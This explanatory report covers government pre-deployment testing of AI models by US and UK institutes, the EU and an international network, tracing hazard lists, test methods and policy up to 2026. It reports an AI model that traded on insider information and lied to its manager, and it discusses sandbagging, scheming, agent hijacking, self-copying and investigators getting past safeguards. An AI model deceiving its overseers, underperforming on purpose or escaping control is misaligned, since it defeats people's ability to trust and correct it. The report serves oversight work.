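# Government testing of AI models before release: from cyber attacks to biological risk, agent security and deception

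## What happens when a government tests an AI model before release?

In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company that built an AI model test it before the public can use it. AI models are the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test their models at length themselves and also let in some outside testers, including two government bodies, one American and one British. The government testers look mainly for national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make progress toward a biological weapon.

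ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compared AI testing with car crash tests. The US road-safety agency runs cars with dummies in them into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI developers, by contrast, submit their models for testing voluntarily. The government testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

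### The two government testers

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST (2024) traced to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was renamed CAISI in June 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses "CAISI" for all three periods.

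UK AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's.

### The agreement

Taking part is voluntary, so a test starts with an agreement. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these let the government evaluate models before public release and also cover assessment after release and other research. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements dating from 2024, which they had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, therefore counted all five major American developers as participants.

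NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That figure includes tests from both before and after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI tested early enough to affect a launch.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A realistic test of a weapons or hacking risk may have to draw on secret knowledge of particular attackers and their methods, which officials cannot enter into a company's ordinary systems. However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mandate as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. This suggests that other agencies lead classified evaluations, though NIST does not say so explicitly. Evaluators from across government may take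 part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.

At least one company, Microsoft, helps design some of the tests as well as handing over its models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared datasets and test methods with NIST, along with a parallel agreement with UK AISI. This brings in expertise the government lacks, but makes the testers somewhat less independent of the company they are testing.

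### Choosing the hazard

CAISI concentrates its testing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI began with a wider list that also included effects on society and systems that act on their own. Both lists have changed over time. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every model, and said that it chose models by their likely risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them.

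Once testers have identified a hazard, they need to explain how a model's ability could lead to harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this risk modelling. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the example of a model that writes code well. Testers have to work out how that skill could contribute to an attack on critical infrastructure before they can use a coding score to judge danger. They then design the test around that explanation. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, they should ask the model the sort of questions an inexperienced person would type, which they can take from recordings of such people using a model. Where a direct test would be dangerous, testers substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, and then have to check with specialists that the substitute is fair.

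### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, just as timing a sprinter over 100 metres measures how fast they can run. When the skill is dangerous, a low score is reassuring. For example, the model might fail to break into a practice network.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. It is like leaving a wallet on a park bench and watching from a distance to see whether the finder hands it in. Any passer-by could keep the money, so the test doesn't measure ability. The result is reassuring if the model behaves harmlessly.

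UK AISI showed an early example at the summit where the government launched the institute. Apollo Research, a partner organisation, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and told it that insider trading was illegal. Messages then warned the model that the company might go bankrupt, and a "colleague" passed it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about the trade. The AI Safety Institute (2024) cautioned that this demonstration covered a single case and couldn't show how often models would behave this way in real use. Good behaviour in one staged situation is likewise weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

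A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards, which include trained refusals, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and account bans. The more effort it takes, the better the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. Its testers still found weaknesses in every system they examined, so even the best safeguards tested so far can be broken with enough effort.

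If a model cannot do a harmful task even when experts try to make it, weak safeguards against that task matter little, but they matter a great deal if it can.

### Access to the model

The public version of a model is usually the wrong one for a capability test. If a tester asks how to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure and the model refuses, the refusal counts as a failure to answer, even though the model may be able to answer. Anyone who later finds a way past the refusal can use that ability, so testers have to remove or bypass refusals to measure it.

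UK AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. In the US, NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Some tests may therefore run with the refusals still in place, which would make a low score much harder to interpret.

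Tests of a model's safeguards need those safeguards in place, and they go faster if the testers know how the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company helped UK AISI test its defences against biological misuse by providing helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts so that the testers could continue where an ordinary user would have lost access. UK AISI credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with giving it this depth of access. Such access makes the results harder to interpret because, as OpenAI noted, some of the failures would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

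As well as access to software, UK AISI wants regular conversations with the developer's evaluation staff, who know the model's quirks and can share internal results for comparison. It also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, because a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them and undermine the tests' integrity. In return, the institute protects the developer's secrets by giving each major company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name and restricting information to named lists of staff.

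### Elicitation

Once testers have the right version of the model, they still have to draw out what it can do, which is called elicitation. They may reword the instructions so that the model breaks a task into parts, or give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They may also have it produce many answers and keep the best. Often they build an agent, which is a model with tools and a goal that can take many steps without a person approving each one. They can also train the model further on the type of task being tested.

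The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training would have. A tester who doesn't use these techniques may greatly underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do.

A low capability score is evidence of safety only if the testers made a thorough effort to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A sound test shows that a model is at least as capable as its score, because the model did those tasks, but it doesn't rule out greater ability. Similarly, a sprinter who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres may be slow, or may have been jogging or wearing the wrong shoes. UK AISI conceded in *Early lessons* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to the most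 that a well-motivated user might get from a model.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is, if testers tune their instructions on the same tasks they later use for scoring. UK AISI therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

### Runs and baselines

The American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 shows how these steps fit together. The model is long out of date, but the published account is unusually complete. The institutes had access for a limited period before the release on 5 December. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they asked the model sets of questions, and another model graded most of the answers before a human checked them. They also ran o1 as an agent, which worked on each task until it succeeded or used up its allotted steps. Scientific experts watched the model at work to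 better understand its strengths and limits. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

To interpret a model's score, testers compare it with the scores of people or other models. The people may be experts or inexperienced, depending on the threat. Choices such as how much time volunteers get and whether they may use the internet can change the result of a human comparison. The institutes compared o1 with four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. o1 solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges in the American set, while the best of the four solved 35%. On the apprentice-level tasks in the British set, o1 solved 36% and the best of the four solved 46%.

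So o1 came out ahead on one set of tasks and behind on the other. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The version tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their instructions and added simple ways for the agent to recover from mistakes, but NIST acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. The British result is therefore poor evidence that o1 is the weaker model at hacking.

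Time limits all of this. In *Early lessons* UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level triggers the next:

| Level | What testers do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, some work by human experts | One to two weeks |
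| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes studies of people working with the model | Several weeks |

The scheme saves effort, but it depends on the light tests catching everything, and UK AISI listed whether they do as an open question. The institute designs its tests and drafts the report's format before a model arrives to save time. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version of the model, though nobody has settled how similar the two versions must be.

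### The report and the release

The findings go to the developer. OpenAI had the o1 results before it released the model, and the public got a summary on 18 December, thirteen days after the release. Some tests involve repeated rounds of testing and fixes. When UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025, the testers probed a prototype, the company strengthened it, and the testers tried again, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by training the filters further. The institute judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

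The developer can choose whether to respond in this way. UK AISI stated in 2024 that it is not a regulator, does not aim to declare any system "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. The American agreements are also voluntary. When CAISI signed the three new ones in May 2026, Tom's Hardware noted reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review before release. The framework that followed in August was a voluntary one for testing hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is hard for outsiders to check how the framework works in detail. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about it, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

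## Which hazards have governments tested for, and how has the list changed?

Governments were considering biological risk and deception before 2026, although that year's events could suggest that they started with hacking and then moved on to other hazards. In 2023 American companies promised outside checks for biological risk, and a US president put deception on a list of AI dangers. American and British testers looked for biological risk in 2024. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing whether advanced AI models can hack, and two months later a presidential task force named biosecurity and the control of AI models among its concerns.

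Much of the confusion about which hazards governments have tested for comes from counting different kinds of government action. A government can name a hazard in a policy document, get companies to make a promise about it, propose a law on it, or have its staff test a model for it. Naming a hazard is the easiest of these, so governments have always named more hazards than they have tested for.

### The lists of 2023

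In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including a promise to let independent experts check their models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* traces the American tests back to this promise. The commitments also asked companies to consider chemical and radiological risks, what models could do when connected to tools, whether models could copy themselves, and bias.

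In these commitments, companies made promises about their own testing. The commitments didn't require them to show unreleased models to a government, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI existed yet.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, which gave part of the list some legal force. The order gave three examples of dangers. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example covers most of what people now call deceptive AI, but the order contained no test for it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended the reporting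 requirement.

Britain also began with a broad list. One of the first things UK AISI showed the public was a model deceiving its manager, in the insider-trading demonstration at the November 2023 summit. But this was a single staged case, far from a routine test.

### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI published its first results in May 2024. It had tested five unnamed, publicly available models in four areas: hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to act as agents, and safeguards. In June Anthropic announced that the institute had also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart.

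The first joint American and British test came that autumn. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the two institutes published their findings on 19 November. They had tested it in four domains:

- biological capabilities
- cyber capabilities
- software and AI development
- the effectiveness of its safeguards

"Software and AI development" covers the work of engineers who build AI systems. A model that does this work well could help its developer build stronger models faster, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. The American testers found that in most cases publicly known methods got past the version of the safeguards they tested.

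The joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. It did not include a safeguard test, so the published list of domains was one shorter than in November. The shorter list is probably weak evidence of the two governments' priorities, since the institutes had only limited time with each model.

The first two joint tests the institutes published both covered biology and hacking. They measured what the models could do and, in one case, how well the safeguards worked. Neither tested how a model behaves when it has a choice, such as whether an agent would break security limits without being told to, or whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. Apollo Research, the group behind the insider-trading demonstration, did test o1 for scheming against its users and developers, but it worked with OpenAI and not for either government.

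The larger change after 2024 was that governments began to ask what a model might do while working for people, as well as what people could do with it. "From cyber to everything else" is therefore a poor description of the change. Governments have done much less to test models' own behavior than the documents of 2023 might suggest.

### "Demonstrable risks"

When the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, it also narrowed the institute's list of hazards to "demonstrable risks". According to Rozen and Godoy, these include cyber attacks on American infrastructure, and the scientists also want to make it harder for adversaries to corrupt American developers' training data or to use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. Under Biden, the same group of scientists had released voluntary guidelines on problems such as models leaking private health information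 or giving incorrect answers.

Testing only for "demonstrable" hazards would favour some hazards over others. Testers can demonstrate a hacking skill by having a model break into a practice network, but they cannot as easily demonstrate that a future agent will escape its operators' control. Such a policy would therefore tend to leave out loss of control until something had gone wrong.

CAISI's work was broader than this summary of its priorities. In January 2025, before it was renamed CAISI, the American institute published work on agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. CAISI later worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Rozen and Godoy report that this work exposed a flaw that could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the systems the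 agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. Anthropic gave CAISI released and unreleased models, and patched the weaknesses that the testers found in its safeguards.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives, a concern the joint tests of 2024 had not covered. It also compared the models' resistance to hijacking and misuse with that of American models. DeepSeek had already released the models, so this was not a pre-deployment test, but it shows that a change of government can add a hazard to the list as well as remove one.

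In July 2025 the administration promised to work with companies to vet their models for "national security risks". Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* treats the May 2026 agreements as fulfilling that pledge, and describes their targets as ranging from cyber attacks to military misuse. Before the events of that summer, then, the American government had a testing center whose remit covered biology and chemistry, and agreements that let the center test models before release.

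### The executive order of June 2026

Anthropic's new model, Mythos, narrowed the public discussion to hacking. Reuters reported in May that the model's hacking ability had alarmed US officials. Trump called off a planned signing of an executive order on AI because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he did not want the government to slow innovation. On 2 June he signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

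In the executive order described in Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), security mostly means computer security. The order also dealt with hiring government cybersecurity specialists. For testing, it gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a voluntary channel through which developers could bring models to the government before release.

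The channel is for "covered frontier models", a term the order left undefined. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that officials were to set the threshold using the classified process. The government therefore measures hacking ability and also uses it to decide which models it asks to see. Under that wording, a model that was outstanding at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, however useful it might be to someone making a weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements.

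Security agencies are mainly responsible for the new tests. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. The secretary of war, as the administration calls the defense secretary, also has a role. The NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, administers the classified benchmarks, which makes the new tests separate from CAISI's unclassified evaluations.

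Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider including that period in their launch plans. Thirty days would be comfortable for a standard test in UK AISI's pilot scheme but tight for the scheme's most thorough level, especially if the developer had to fix something and have the testers check the fix.

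The order does not compel any company to take part. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes the order as stating that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". Skadden thinks the framework could still become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

The Trump administration was already testing AI models before release, and for more hazards than hacking, when the president issued his AI cybersecurity order. CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the previous year and had signed three more companies a month before the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation", which is hard to accept as it stands. The order may well have been the first time the president himself set terms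 for such tests.

### The framework nobody has published

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the tests were ready. Rozen (2026) notes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump had ordered the framework in June, before those disclosures.

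The official did not explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the morning of the White House's briefing for them. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If that is right, the August announcement formalized existing tests rather than starting new ones.

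There was soon talk of testing more models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* noted that people familiar with the plans had told Politico the tests would cover only American developers' top products. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Testing before release is especially important for these models because developers cannot take back downloaded copies. The change would add models to the cyber tests, but would not add tests for biology or deception.

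The administration decided to keep the framework secret. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, the public is not told which companies the framework covers, what the evaluation criteria are, or who the "trusted partners" are that may get early access to models. The commentary argues that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but that this does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model. It also argues that secrecy invites suspicion of political favouritism whether the government passes a model or objects to it.

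Semafor was less concerned about secret safety testing. It agreed that nobody would accept this for cars or medicines, but thought the government didn't have much to hide yet, because the science of AI safety is young and most of the expertise is in private companies. It saw the framework's main practical value as giving the government early knowledge of what is coming. Some of that knowledge could be useful for attack and defence, which it considered a reason for keeping it private.

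That is a fair reason to classify the test questions, but a weaker reason to withhold the list of hazards, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing. Officials have described only a test of hacking ability, and because of the secrecy, nobody outside the process can check whether the tests cover other hazards.

Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that by early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing federal agencies over the framework, amid allegations that it could be used to conceal corruption. Later that month, CBS News found that the framework was still confidential and that the White House had not indicated when it might publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even disclose that a review took place.

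The public therefore learns about individual reviews from companies that choose to discuss them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". This is decent evidence that at least one major model went through a review, but not of what the reviewers found. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused, in a letter, to give Protect Democracy the key documents, according to The Information.

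### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that he called "morally binding". It deals more directly with how AI systems behave than the June order did. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

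The first promise describes agents that break security limits on their own. The auditors' task could also include deception, since a model that deceives its designers is presumably not working as they intended. The reported terms do not mention it specifically, however. So the list of hazards grew in September, but the companies agreed to submit to private auditors, and the Accord did not give CAISI or the NSA any new tests to run.

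Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

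The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period would end on 12 February 2027. Its members also decided that day to ask Trump's science advisers for a report on the dangers of AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

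This is the closest thing the United States has to a plan for extending the tests from hacking to biology and to agents that escape control. The advisers will report on the risks, but the government may or may not then test for them. "Model control" could mean technical tests of whether an agent stays within its limits, or only rules about who pays when it doesn't. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* noted that the White House account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or regulations.

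So far the task force has put more effort into incident reporting than into testing. It plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and defeated safeguards. Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority, and MeriTalk (2026) reported that the task force was considering making it mandatory. Clayton pointed to agents that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Incident reports can help testers decide what to look for next, but only after a failure has occurred.

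Meanwhile, CAISI's work has become harder to track. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had started asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer appearing. Biology and chemistry remain among CAISI's priorities, and it may still be testing for them regularly, but the public has little means of knowing.

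### Bills and promises in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much wider proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part before deploying them, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if they deployed a model without complying.

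The bill's list of dangers includes loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", which broadly means a system deceiving the people responsible for it. The bill would therefore cover both hazards missing from the 2024 joint tests, and it would make testing compulsory. It is still a proposal and will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends. The senators would then have to reintroduce it after the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

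A bipartisan discussion draft came out in the same week as Trump's June order. Pillsbury (2026) does not name it, but it is probably the draft Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Neither provision adds a hazard to the government's tests. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce a bill.

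The latest push came from a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked two of the services for a plan for a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two for a plan to attack the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) found that the requests triggered safeguards on all four, but the investigators got past them each time and had a plan from each service in less than 12 hours.

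These hazards differ from the ones CAISI concentrates on. The bomb was a conventional explosive, and the plans for the grid involved a drone and firearms, with no hacking. The products had been on the market for some time, so the exercise could inform the public but could not catch problems before release. *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (MeriTalk, 2026) reported that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the companies. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. The test is good evidence that people can defeat the safeguards on consumer products, but much weaker evidence of how much the models would add to what a determined attacker could already find out.

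Senator Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who had requested the audit, responded on 18 November by calling for legislation. She is to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and promised an early hearing. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) adds that she raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. She did not specify any hazards, and no legislative text has been agreed.

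### Britain's longer list

UK AISI's list has changed in a different direction. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, replacing "safety" with "security", it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute continued to work on models that act against their users' wishes. In April 2025 its researchers published tests of the skills an agent would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission, and in the same year it supported a public contest in which people tried to hijack agents.

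By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the institute was publishing results on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, loss of control, and some effects on society. Loss of control included self-copying and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The institute's published work had by then covered all six hazards in this history in some form, but the depth varied greatly. For example, a test of whether a model can copy itself does not show whether it would try.

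Biology has become more prominent since then. In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In October EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported recent UK AISI findings on models' biology skills, so the institute has evidently kept testing for this hazard and publishing at least some results.

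### The European Union's four risks

The European Union wrote its list into a legal system. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, shows developers one way to meet those duties. It names four risks that they must always assess:

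- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, when a model distorts what people believe or do, on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions

Loss of control covers agents that escape their limits and models that deceive their overseers. Harmful manipulation also involves deception, but of the public or decision-makers. The American tests that officials have described do not include this category.

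Under the Code, developers do most of the testing and must assess these risks before putting a model on the European market. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine developers that break the rules. These powers are compulsory and cover a published list of four hazards, whereas the test that the White House finished the same week is voluntary, secret and limited to one. Having these powers doesn't mean that the Commission has used them, or that it has the staff and methods to evaluate models well.

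### Joint exercises

Governments have also tested models in larger groups. Ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its first exercise used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The testers measured the model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text, none of which is a national security hazard.

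In 2025 the members tested two open-weight models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu. They began testing agents in July. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on hacking.

These exercises tested general quality first, then safeguards, then agents, so hacking came last. Unlike pre-deployment tests, they used models that were already public, and the members mainly wanted to learn whether institutes in different countries would get comparable results with a shared method. Small choices about prompts or scoring can make the same model look safe in one country's tests and dangerous in another's, and a government needs to know about that before it relies on someone else's findings.

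### Hazards by body

The dates below are those of the first documented test or demonstration, including some on models that were already public.

| Hazard | United States | UK AISI | European Union | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Joint test, November 2024. In use, with a separate voluntary framework since August 2026 | May 2024. In use | Developers must assess it. Commission can evaluate since August 2026 | July 2025 exercise |
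| Biological and chemical misuse | Joint test of biology, November 2024. Still a CAISI priority, but CAISI has stopped publishing | May 2024. In use | Developers must assess it. Commission can evaluate since August 2026 | Not a subject of the three exercises |
| Defeated safeguards | Joint test, November 2024. CAISI has since tested with companies; GAO tested released products in 2026 | May 2024. In use | Part of developers' wider duties, not one of the four risks | 2025 exercise in ten languages |
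| Hijacked agents | January 2025. CAISI later tested ChatGPT Agent | 2025 public contest. In use | Not one of the four risks | Data leaks and fraud by agents, July 2025 |
| Agents that break security limits on their own | No announced government test. Companies made a voluntary promise in September 2026; report commissioned in October | Self-copying skills, April 2025. In use | Falls under loss of control, which developers must assess | Not a subject of the three exercises |
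| Deception of overseers | No announced government test. Proposed in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Staged demonstration, November 2023. Sandbagging results published in 2025 | Falls under loss of control, which developers must assess | Not a subject of the three exercises |

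## How do testers measure whether a model can carry out a cyber attack?

Hacking is the easiest of the hazards to test for, mostly because testers can build a realistic imitation of a computer network, have a model attack it without hurting anyone, and wipe it afterwards. They can also check the result automatically. If the goal is to obtain a hidden password, a program can check whether the model found it, so nobody has to judge the answer. Testers can also time human security experts on the same tasks, then describe a model's ability by how many hours of skilled work the tasks it completes would take. This ease of testing may partly explain why the US framework of August 2026 tests for hacking and, as far as officials have said, nothing else.

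Even a score that a machine can check is only as informative as the task it measures. Testers therefore use several types of task, from written questions to attacks on whole networks. The more realistic tasks take much longer to build and run.

### From written questions to whole networks

UK AISI began in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat window. Testers can ask hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but a model that can explain how an attack works may still be unable to carry one out.

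In capture-the-flag challenges, which human hackers also use for practice and competition, the model has to find a weakness in a small target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". UK AISI sorts its challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

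These challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack may require dozens of steps on many machines. The model can also assume there is a weakness to find, because someone put one there. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute decided to build its own, larger tests because existing ones lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

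Another type of test measures whether AI can find flaws in software. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest to build AI systems that find and repair them, which ended in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reported that the organisers planted 70 flaws, and that the seven finalists' systems found 54 (77%) and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found only 37% of the known flaws. Expert teams spent years building these systems around AI models, so the results don't show what a model could do by itself.

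Because DARPA planted the flaws, it could calculate the percentage found. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws ordinary software contains, so a model that finds five could have found nearly all of them or hardly any. Finding previously undiscovered flaws is still strong evidence of skill, because the model cannot have copied the answer from anywhere.

To attack a system through a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI and UK AISI measured this skill when they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test that gives the model a flaw and measures how often it can develop a complete exploit. The test doesn't cover finding the flaw or anything an attacker does after getting in.

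To test a multi-step attack, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services. Experts build them for AISI with a chain of vulnerabilities, and the model has to exploit each one to reach the next. The model starts with a foothold in the network, so these ranges don't test the initial break-in. The early ones also had no one trying to stop the attack.

### "The Last Ones"

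UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it, but has not reported timing anyone on the full range.

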